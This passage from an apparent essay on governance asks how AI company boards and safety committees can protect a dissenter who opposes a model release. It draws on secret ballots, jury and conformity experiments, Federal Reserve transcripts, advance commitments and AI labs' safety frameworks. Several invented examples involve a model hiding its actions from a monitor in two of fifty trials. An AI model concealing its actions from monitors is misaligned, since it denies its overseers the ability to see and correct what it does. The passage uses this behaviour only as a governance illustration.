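This suggests a secret ballot helps most when the person pressing for the launch is the chief executive. But even in private, the students followed the higher-ranked player twice as often as the lower-ranked one, although skill at counting dots is no guide to taste in pictures. A chief executive knows more than most directors about the company's models, so status may sway private votes more in a boardroom. However, the students had no reason to care about the pictures, and a director who believes a release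 could kill people should be harder to sway.

In all these experiments, people heard the others before they answered privately. That resembles an open discussion followed by a secret final vote, which appears to remove about 40% to 70% of the pressure.

### Voting before anyone speaks

A private vote before the discussion removes more of the pressure on dissenters than a secret ballot after it, because the members have not yet heard one another. Elster, in *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, points out that classical Athens went further, forbidding jurors to deliberate and making them vote in secret, and that Brazil does the same today. A board needs discussion because its members often hold different pieces of the evidence, but it can find out what each of them thinks first.

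Suppose a board has seven directors, and each has a 30% chance of privately doubting a release, independently of the others. A director with doubts will then have at least one ally among the other six 88% of the time (1 − 0.7^6). She will have two or more allies 58% of the time, and she will be part of a majority 26% of the time.

In an open meeting, a dissenter may never learn that others share her doubts. If the chief executive speaks first and two colleagues agree, a doubter who speaks fourth may keep quiet, and so may another who speaks sixth. Directors in Warther's model stay silent for the same reason. A private first vote shows them how many others have doubts before anyone has to risk objecting openly.

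The 88% chance of having an ally depends on the invented 30% chance that each of the others doubts the release. If the dissenter's worry comes from a test no one else has seen, each of the others may have only a 10% chance of doubting the release, and her chance of having an ally falls to 47%. In that case, she should show them the test before the vote.

A private first vote can also give a dissenter good reason to change her mind. If the result is 6 to 1, she knows that the six didn't copy one another in the meeting, so their agreement is stronger evidence, unless they all relied on the same briefing. Giving way is therefore more likely to be justified after such a vote than after members have stated their views aloud in turn.

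### Voting secretly at the end

A secret ballot protects a dissenter only if someone else could have cast the dissenting vote. Suppose six of the seven directors have spoken in favour of a release, and the board then votes by secret ballot. If the result is 6 to 1, everyone knows the seventh director voted no, unless one of the six voted against the position they had stated. A director who foresees this is under almost as much pressure as in an open vote.

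OpenAI's board had a similar problem in 2023. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were very unlikely to vote for their own removal, so even in a secret ballot, the result would have shown that the other four directors had all voted for it.

The person counting the votes could announce only that the release was approved, without saying whether the vote was 6 to 1 or 7 to 0. This would hide the dissenter, but the other directors wouldn't know that anyone had dissented, so they would have no reason to look at the evidence again.

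Secrecy may also make it easier to recant. Kerr and MacCoun (1985), in *The effects of jury size and polling method*, had 612 students deliberate on armed robbery cases in mock juries of 3, 6 or 12. Some juries voted by secret written ballot and others by show of hands. When the evidence was closely balanced, juries of the usual sizes were less likely to hang if they used secret ballots.

Secret ballots seem to make jurors less likely to hold out, probably because a juror who has raised her hand for acquittal has a position to defend in front of the others, while one who wrote it on a slip of paper can change sides without losing face. In an AI leadership group, a secret ballot would let colleagues who voted for release join a safety dissenter without embarrassment, but it would also let her drop her objection without explaining why. The second probably happens more often, because majorities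 usually win.

In Waters and Hans's survey of real jurors, by contrast, 53% of those who held out until the jury hung said it had used a secret ballot, compared with 47% of those who disagreed with the verdict but went along and 37% of those who agreed with it. Among jurors who favoured acquittal, those who held out were more likely than those who gave way to have had a secret ballot, even after Waters and Hans controlled for the jurors' certainty and view of the evidence.

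But the juries chose their own voting method. Those that already disagreed may have used secret ballots to keep the peace, and Waters and Hans say that secret ballots are more likely in contentious cases. Kerr and MacCoun's comparison is better evidence of the ballot's own effect, although their jurors were students who knew that no one would go to prison.

### Anonymous rounds

The Delphi method keeps members anonymous during the discussion as well as the vote. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it with colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. Members answer a question privately and give their reasons. A coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the members answer again. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

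In an early test of anonymous estimation, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of a hundred, and their last by a factor of about two. Nobody knows whether the final answers were closer to the truth. People who see that their estimates are far from the middle tend to move towards it. Anonymity does not prevent this effect, which is called informational influence.

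The summary should therefore include reasons as well as numbers. Suppose six directors put the chance of serious harm from a release at between 1% and 5%, and the seventh puts it at 40%. If the coordinator reports only the middle answer, 3%, the seventh director will probably lower her estimate. If the coordinator also passes on her reason, that the model hid its actions from a monitor in two tests out of fifty, the others can check it and judge it without knowing whether it came from the colleague who always worries.

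The method is slow and suits estimates better than decisions. In a group of seven, a technical argument may also reveal who wrote it, and a research chief can expect little anonymity on questions that only her team has studied. Even then, her colleagues will have read her argument before they react to her.

### Why experts hide disagreement

Pressure on a dissenter can also come from people outside the group. Economists have studied committees whose members want both to make the right decision and to look competent to outsiders, who may offer them their next job.

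Bauke Visser and Otto Swank showed in 2007 why such a committee wants to appear united. Competent people tend to reach the right answer, and so to agree. Outsiders who see a committee disagree can infer that some members are probably not very competent. Members who are unsure of their own ability therefore have a reason to hide disagreement.

A secret discussion doesn't solve this problem, because outsiders can still draw conclusions from the decision. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models three members who are all sceptical at first of a change that is worthwhile only if all three find evidence for it. Suppose outsiders think each member has a 50% chance of being competent, that competent members always read the evidence correctly, and that the others guess. If the committee makes the change, outsiders can infer that all three agreed, and they raise their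 estimate of that chance to 64%. If it doesn't, they lower the estimate to 46%.

Suppose that two members find evidence for the change and one finds evidence against it. The right decision is to wait, but all three will look better if they go ahead, and they sometimes will if they care enough about their reputations. The same could happen on a safety committee known to approve a release only when everyone is satisfied, because approval makes all of its members look good, including the one who wasn't satisfied.

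If outsiders can see the discussion, they can also see the disagreement, so this temptation disappears. But the members still want to hide their differences, which gives them a reason to settle them at a lunch before the meeting, where nobody takes notes. Swank and colleagues conclude that this is no worse than a closed meeting if everyone attends the lunch. If some members are left out, the committee decides with less information. A known dissenter seems the most likely to be left out.

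The economist Gilat Levy reached a different result by assuming that members know how good they are. According to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018), Levy found that visible votes then lead members to take contrary positions more often, since an unexpected vote can make a member look clever. Secrecy doesn't guarantee honest votes in this model either. So an outside director who is unsure of her grasp of the technology may conform when others can see her vote, while a confident expert may exaggerate her disagreement. This gives some theoretical support to colleagues who suspect a research chief of showing off, though it can't establish whether she is.

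### When the Federal Reserve published its debates

The best real-world test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time. Its decisions have historically followed the chair's preference much more closely than any other member's, according to UT Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025).

Members of the US Federal Open Market Committee disagreed more than their votes showed. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared the votes with transcripts of the discussions that preceded them. Members formally dissented 7.5% of the time, while Meade first put the rate of disagreement in discussions of short-term interest rates at about 30%. Meade lowered the second figure after two other researchers pointed out an error, but still concluded that members disagreed much more often than they formally dissented.

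Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were then wiped. In October 1993, while the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The committee agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later all new ones, with a five-year delay. The chair, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could now compare what members said when they thought no outsider would find out with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

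Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, made this comparison for meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993. Their 2004 working paper found this for proposals on both the current interest rate and the likely direction of future policy. But the economy also changed over those years, so members may have had less to disagree about.

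Hansen and colleagues tried to get round this by comparing newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. The researchers used software to sort the words of the transcripts into topics, and looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. Members first presented their prepared readings of the economy. They then discussed what to do, and Greenspan opened this part by stating his own view.

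Publication affected the two parts differently. In the first, newer members cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, meaning that people prepare better when others will judge their work. In the second part, newer members conformed more. Again relative to the veterans, they made about a third fewer statements, asked half as many questions, kept to a narrower range of topics, and used less of the language associated with dissent.

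The evidence that members asked fewer questions and made fewer statements is stronger than the evidence that they dissented less. Dissenting language changed by only about 3.5%, and when Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of who had disagreed, they found no reliable difference between newer and older members.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, because after publication other members, especially Greenspan, took up more of the newer members' topics. However, a member who brings useful figures to a meeting may still fail to say that the chair is wrong, and a safety committee needs her to do both.

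*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) used a model of how members vote and data from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how publication affected members' recommendations. It found that publication reduced dissent but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation, mainly because members held back their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. Publication helped in recessions and did harm in booms, so the overall gain depends on treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad. That assumption fits a safety committee poorly, since releasing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

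Federal Reserve members always saw one another's votes, so the studies show what happens when outsiders can follow the debate, not what a secret ballot does. That is a different kind of exposure from facing an angry chief executive. The clearest lesson for AI companies is that people prepare better when someone will check their work and speak more freely in private. A company can get some of both benefits by recording who brought each piece of evidence and leaving names out of the first exchange of opinions.

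### Accountability and the minutes

A secret final vote protects other directors as well as the dissenter. A director who wants the launch because she owns shares can vote for it without having to defend her choice. If the model then does serious harm, neither the public nor a court can tell who approved it. The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests that a director voting in secret may prepare less carefully.

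Company law creates a more immediate problem for the dissenter. Most American states have drawn on the American Bar Association's Model Business Corporation Act for their own company law. Section 8.24 of the Act treats a director who is present when the board acts as having agreed, unless she objected at the start to holding the meeting, has her dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or gives written notice of it. She must give that notice to the chair before the meeting ends, or to the company immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour can't use these exceptions.

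After a secret 6 to 1 vote, the law would therefore presume that the dissenting director had agreed. She could protect herself only by giving up her anonymity. With the written notice, she could identify herself to an independent chair instead of the whole board, but directors can generally inspect their company's records, so her colleagues could find out.

Delaware hasn't adopted the Model Act, and its narrower rule lets directors escape liability for unlawful dividends and share purchases by having their dissent entered in the minutes. Even so, a director there who later has to show that she opposed a release will want a record with her name on it. Chinese regulators penalised independent directors less often if they had dissented, and a secret vote would have left those directors with no proof of their dissent.

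These objections apply much less to a private vote before the discussion. That vote isn't binding, so the board hasn't yet acted and no director has agreed to anything. The board can then discuss the release and hold a final vote with names, and a dissenter can have her objection and reasons entered in the minutes. Holding both votes keeps each director accountable for the decision and lets her give an honest opinion before the pressure begins.

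The vote has to be actually private. If members vote through company-run software, they may reasonably suspect that someone can look up their answers, so an outside lawyer should collect and count the votes. Members should give a reason with each vote, and the chair should read out the reasons against release before anyone argues for it. The board can then discuss a lone member's objection without her having to identify herself.

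The minutes should also give the count from the first vote, without names. If the minutes show that three of seven directors had doubts at nine o'clock and all seven approved the release at noon, an auditor can ask what the directors learned in between. There may be a good answer, such as a new test result. Company lawyers may object that the record would help anyone who later sued. But it would be one of the few ways to count how often directors recant, and it wouldn't expose any of them.

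This design doesn't protect the dissenter during the final vote, when her colleagues can see how she votes. If the first vote showed that she was alone, she will face about as much pressure in the final vote as she would have without the first one. A safety committee made up of staff could keep its final vote secret too, since the Model Act's presumption covers only directors. That would suit a committee that only advises, but if the committee can stop a release, the people affected by its decisions have a strong claim to know who made them.

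## Does committing in advance help?

A director may find it easier to vote openly against her colleagues if she wrote down her view before the meeting. An advance commitment is a position, threshold or action that someone fixes and records before the pressure begins. In the main experiment on the subject, people who wrote down their judgments were much more likely to stick to them. AI companies' rules for themselves have held up less well, because the companies can rewrite them.

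### Writing an answer down first

The experiment comes from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). They gave 101 psychology students at New York University Solomon Asch's line task twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory. In each series of 18 rounds, what appeared to be three other students gave the same wrong answer 12 times, so a student could copy the group's mistake up to 24 times in total.

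Some students sat with three confederates and answered aloud. Others sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons, and watched lights that they thought showed the other students' answers but that the experimenters controlled. A third set also sat behind partitions but believed they were competing as a team for Broadway tickets, which would go to every member of the five most accurate groups out of 20.

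In some versions, the students wrote down their own answer in each round before they learned anyone else's. They used one of three materials:

- an unsigned sheet of paper, which they threw away afterwards
- a signed sheet, which they knew they would hand to the experimenter
- a Magic Pad, a writing toy with a plastic cover that wipes the page when lifted, which they cleared after every round.

The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that students gave the group's wrong answer. Each cell had 11 to 15 students.

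| | Wrote nothing | Magic Pad | Unsigned paper | Signed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | not tested | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |
| Behind partitions, competing as a team | 12.47 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Writing on paper cut the errors by 64% to 77%, while the partitions alone cut them by 16%. This suggests that a written record protects a dissenter better than secrecy, although Deutsch and Gerard admit that many students behind the partitions didn't realise that the others couldn't identify them.

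The Magic Pad cut errors by about a third. Nobody else would know what a student had written on it, so this part of the effect must come from the student himself, who couldn't later persuade himself that he had been unsure of an answer he had written down. Writing on paper cut errors much more. After seeing the results, Deutsch and Gerard suspected that ink made students feel that someone could see they had changed their answer, even on a sheet they were going to throw away. Another possible explanation is that students using paper could see their earlier answers, while those with the pad started each round with a blank page.

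If the hunch is right, normative influence can help a dissenter as well as wear her down, because she also wants to avoid looking inconsistent. The signed sheets went to the experimenter, not to the people contradicting the student. A dissenter could likewise leave her record with an independent chair or the company secretary without telling the colleagues she expects to oppose her.

The experiment also helps answer a question Asch couldn't settle: whether people who yield early keep yielding because of their character or because they have already yielded once. Students made more errors when they judged lines from memory. About half of them started with this harder series, and they averaged 5.71 errors across both series, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the easier one. Since the experimenters chose the order, character can't easily explain the difference. Deutsch and Gerard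 concluded that yielding once makes it easier to yield again. A dissenter should therefore write down her view before the first meeting on a release.

The students in the team competition copied the group's mistakes about half the time. Seven of the 15 said, without being asked, that they had felt obliged to the others. Executives who share a launch bonus are in a situation more like theirs than like that of the other students. But Deutsch and Gerard had nobody in the team condition write anything down, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written record works in groups that share a reward, where a company would most need it.

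Later experiments fit the idea that a commitment works better when others can see it, although none was designed to test this. Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun's mock jurors seemed to hold out more after a show of hands. The Polish participants first recorded their moral judgments in private, then reversed many of them in front of a group.

Deutsch and Gerard's students were nearly always right at first, so writing down their answers helped them keep correct ones. Writing down an answer would presumably also help someone keep a wrong one.

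### Three kinds of advance commitment

A dissenter can commit herself without anyone's permission by writing down her position, her reasons and the evidence that would change her mind. Stating that evidence in advance lets colleagues tell a justified change of mind from giving in to pressure.

A group can make a dissenter's job easier by adopting an if-then commitment, such as "if the model hides its actions from the monitor, we stop." She then only has to show that the model hid its actions, not persuade six colleagues that it is dangerous. But somebody still has to raise the issue, and the others can reply that two incidents in fifty trials aren't what they had in mind.

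Finally, a company can arrange for an action to happen without a vote. For example, its systems could block a model's release until 28 days of testing are complete. Directors who want to release it sooner would then need a majority, voting on the record, to lift the block. The dissenter wouldn't have to win a vote to stop the release, and no one would have to be the first to object. This only works if the people running the system can't switch the block off themselves, so it depends on who has the power to enforce a delay.

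### The rules AI companies have made

The largest AI companies have published safety frameworks that consist mainly of if-then commitments. Each commitment names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company should have when a model acquires it.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

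The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes what happened next. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Stopped specifying its tests in advance, and moved thorough testing from every three months to every six | Its best tests changed often, and the schedule left too little time to improve them |
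| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching it | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger at that level |
| February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with company plans, industry recommendations and delays that depend on competitors | If one careful company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace |
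| July 2026 | Redefined its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and guaranteed complete risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | The threshold was hard to define, and a growing company needed to restrict sensitive information |

Version 3.4 was still in force in early December 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

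Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has or will soon have a model that passes its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither covers a rival that is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. An employee who wants to invoke the promise must therefore first produce evidence about other companies, and she may know little about them.

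thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments with the February rewrite. In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Anthropic's argument has merit, because a pause by one company does little good if others carry on without safeguards. But competition was foreseeable, and a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive. Anthropic should have stated the condition about competitors in 2023, so that employees and the public knew how far they could rely on the promise.

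OpenAI had made a similar change earlier, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and first check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Under the framework, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Staff on a safety advisory group make recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

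Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In the February 2025 version, the company said its adoption of these safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale or might resist human control.

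By early 2026, all three companies had written their competitors' behaviour into their rules, which makes the rules less useful to a dissenter. The argument she hears most often is probably "If we don't release it, someone less careful will", and the rules no longer exclude it.

A threshold can still lead a company to stop. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August 2026 after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks. If the "Critical" threshold prompted the pause, the framework worked as intended. But OpenAI's leaders may equally have made a fresh judgment that happened to use the same word.

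Anthropic's policy also gives employees some help that applies whatever competitors do. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, and the board receives a summary every quarter. But employees can report a breach only if the policy requires something definite. Since the rewrite, most of its definite requirements concern procedure, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months.

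### Has the company crossed its own line?

In July 2026, Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for a year to bring as much progress as two years would otherwise have brought, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking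 that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

An employee who argued in August that the company had crossed its line would have been arguing over the difference between 1.97 and 2, and nobody can measure that quantity to two decimal places. Someone who wanted to carry on could have cited the same figure just as honestly.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The vague wording therefore let the company act early as well as late, and waiting for firm evidence might have meant acting too late. But outsiders can't easily check the judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

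Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic's planned responses included ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Twenty days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced measures that did slow the company down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that companies must slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to improve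 alignment and protect the model's weights, that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

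Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic keeps the 14-day wait while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

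Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their result only weakly confirms Lifland's because they used the same model as Lifland to estimate the delay.

These estimates measure how much later dangerous systems would arrive, not whether six weeks of security work would make Anthropic's next model harder to steal, which was one of the delay's stated purposes. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly small, since even over six generations of models it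 would add up to only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course for disaster should stop whether or not its rivals do.

The company's leaders decided on the six-week delay when the occasion arose, so it does nothing for someone who objects to the following model. The 14-day wait is an advance commitment that starts when training finishes, whether or not anyone objects. If it also applied to releases, the reviewer in the earlier example, whose company left her nine days for testing, would have a 75% chance of seeing the rare fault instead of 59%. But the wait only helps if someone uses the time for testing, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

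Outsiders also need a way to check that a pause is real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune in September, after an earlier set of temporary pauses, that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

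### When a commitment goes wrong

A rule can lock in an error because the people who wrote it knew less than the people who have to follow it. Anthropic's three-month testing schedule looked prudent in 2023, but keeping it would have been a mistake, because the company found that it pushed teams to test often instead of testing well.

An automatic stop will also sometimes halt a safe model by chance. Suppose a company blocks a release whenever a model hides its actions from a monitor in two or more of 50 trials. A model that does this 1% of the time will be blocked about 9% of the time, and one that does it 10% of the time will be blocked about 97% of the time. If the company repeats the 50 trials after a block, and lifts the block when the model passes, the first model will stay blocked less than 1% of the time and the second about 93% of the time. The second test therefore removes most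 of the false alarms and gives up little protection. The company should write it into the rule beforehand, because otherwise the people who want to launch can keep asking for another try until the model passes.

The people bound by a rule can often rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so no executive can change the policy alone. But Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so in principle it could weaken a rule and rely on the weaker version the same day. In May 2025, it relaxed its insider-security requirement eight days before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards for a model. The reason it gave may well have been sound, but the timing made it hard to tell whether the company was adjusting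 the rule to fit what it had managed to build.

A notice period would help. If any change that weakens a rule took effect only after 60 days, and never applied to a model already in training, nobody could use it to settle a current dispute. A body with no stake in the launch could still approve urgent corrections.

Even a rule that a company later drops does some good, because outsiders can see the change, whereas they can't see an executive quietly withdraw an objection. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, anyone could compare the old and new texts, and the company had to explain itself. More specific commitments are easier to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways past its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons by January 2027, at least as well as the outsiders who earn rewards for doing so in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's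 *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it succeeded in October, though the company assessed the result itself.

Even if nobody rewrites a vague commitment, people can interpret it differently under pressure. "Serious deception" can mean one thing in March and another the night before a launch. A committee can reduce this problem by choosing in advance the test, the number of trials, the result that counts as a failure and the person who runs the test. It can't define everything, since the most worrying behaviour may be something no one predicted. An objection to such behaviour shouldn't count for less because the behaviour isn't on the list.

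### A dissenter's written record

A dissenter can apply the same precautions to her own commitment. The following record is illustrative, and all its details are invented.

- **Decision:** Whether to release the new model on June 15. I am writing this on June 8 at 9 a.m., before I have heard anyone else's view.
- **Position:** I will vote to delay. I put the chance of serious harm at 30%, and I would vote for release if it were below 5%.
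- **Evidence:** The model hid its actions from the monitor in two of 50 trials. I ran the trials myself and have kept the logs. The previous model did it in none.
- **What would change my estimate:** Proof that a fault in the test caused both results, or a fix followed by 150 new trials with no hidden actions, run by someone outside the product team. If the true rate were still 4%, a clean result would happen only about once in 450 attempts.
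- **What would not change it:** The number of people who disagree with me, the announced date, a rival's launch, or the fact that I approved the last model.
- **What could change my vote only:** Evidence that a delay would itself cause serious harm. In that case I will write that I still think the model is dangerous.
- **If I change my mind for a reason not listed here:** I will write the reason down, wait until the next morning, and then decide.
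- **Expiry:** This record lapses on July 1 or when a new version of the model replaces this one, whichever is sooner.
- **Copy:** The independent chair has a dated copy. I can add to it but not edit it.

A dissenter who has signed an objection can also be affected by escalation of commitment. The expiry date and the list of evidence keep her from defending an old opinion out of pride. The chair's copy stops her from softening her original view in hindsight. The trial numbers leave less room for argument about whether the company has met her conditions.

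Deutsch and Gerard didn't test a conditional commitment like this one. It might hold less firmly than a flat answer, since her colleagues can argue over whether each condition has been met. On the evening of June 14, they may say they have run 40 clean trials and that this is close enough. At a true rate of 4%, 40 clean trials would happen about one time in five, and she can point out that she asked for 150.

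## Do allies, outside advisers and appointed critics help?

A dissenter who has written down her position still has to defend it in a room where everyone else disagrees. In Solomon Asch's line experiment, having one ally removed most of the pressure to conform.

### One truthful partner

Asch ran several versions of the experiment in which one other person broke with the majority. This partner was either another unsuspecting student or a confederate instructed to answer correctly. The table gives the rates Asch published in a 1951 book chapter and in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, a 1955 article for Scientific American.

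| Who else broke with the majority | Subjects' wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 32% |
| Another unsuspecting student | 10.4% |
| A confederate who always answered correctly | 5.5% |
| A confederate who always gave a worse answer than the majority | 9% |
| A truthful partner who appeared halfway through | 8.7% once he appeared |
| A truthful partner who joined the majority halfway through | 28.5% once he switched |

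In other accounts, the rate with a truthful partner is as high as 13%, still far below a third. Subjects felt warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had held out.

The partner who was even more wrong than the majority helped the subject almost as much as a truthful one, though he gave no evidence about the lines. He showed that someone could disagree with the group and stay in the room. He also made it easier to believe that the others could be mistaken, so the subject had less reason to doubt his own eyes.

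When a dissenter chose a line that was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's influence fell by only about a third, and most of the subjects' remaining errors were moderate ones like his. A colleague who proposes a two-week delay may similarly make it easier for a safety dissenter to speak, but also draw her towards two weeks when she thinks the tests need three months.

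Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments come closer to an employee's position, because the pressure came from the person in charge. An experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Of 40 volunteers who worked without companions, 26 went on to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused partway through, only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum. Some volunteers may have suspected that the shocks were fake, but that wouldn't easily explain so large a gap.

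### When the partner changes sides

A partner helped Asch's subjects resist the majority only while he disagreed with it. In the version with 27 subjects, 18 never gave in while the partner answered correctly. After six rounds he joined the majority, and the subjects began to give in about as often as people who had been alone from the start.

Asch then had the partner leave the room after saying that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after he left, but less than when the partner had switched to the majority's answers. The subject was alone again but had no reason to think the partner had changed his mind.

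If Asch's findings hold in a boardroom, a dissenter who recants harms her remaining ally more than one who resigns. Ilya Sutskever's public reversal in 2023 was a desertion in Asch's sense. The three directors who had voted with him did not disown the firing, but they still had one another, unlike Asch's subjects, who were left alone.

A dissenter who makes a strategic retreat may be able to limit the damage by saying that she still thinks the release is unsafe and explaining why she is standing aside. Her ally then loses her vote but still has evidence of her judgment. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it fits the difference between the partner who switched sides and the one who left.

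### How good does an ally have to be?

In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine tested whether a supporter has to be credible to reduce conformity. Participants faced a group that gave wrong answers and one supporter who gave right ones. For some participants, the supporter wore very thick glasses and had visibly struggled with an eyesight test. This supporter still reduced conformity on visual questions, but less than one with normal sight did.

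In experiments published in 1968 and 1969, Allen and Levine compared the effects of a supporter who agreed with the participant and a dissenter who rejected the majority's answer but gave an even more extreme one. Both helped participants resist the majority on questions of fact, but only the supporter helped on questions of opinion.

A dispute over a release involves questions of both fact and judgment. Any colleague who breaks the agreement may help the dissenter when the issue is whether a test result is real, even if that colleague misunderstands the test. But when the issue is how much risk is acceptable, she needs someone who shares her judgment. A finance chief who wants to postpone the launch for tax reasons would add a vote but probably wouldn't make her feel less alone.

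Allen and Levine also found that a supporter who answered first helped more than one who answered after most of the majority had spoken. A chair who knows that two members have doubts can therefore call on one of them first.

### One safety director or two

These results are a strong reason to seat at least two safety-minded people on a board or committee. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Christiano will probably achieve more if another member of its safety committee is willing to back him. A less expert ally can still help, but she has to be willing to speak, because in a meeting a silent sympathiser looks like part of the majority.

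Two safety-minded directors may not be enough, because directors miss meetings. If each attends 90% of the time, both will be present at 81% of meetings. With three, at least two will be present at 97%.

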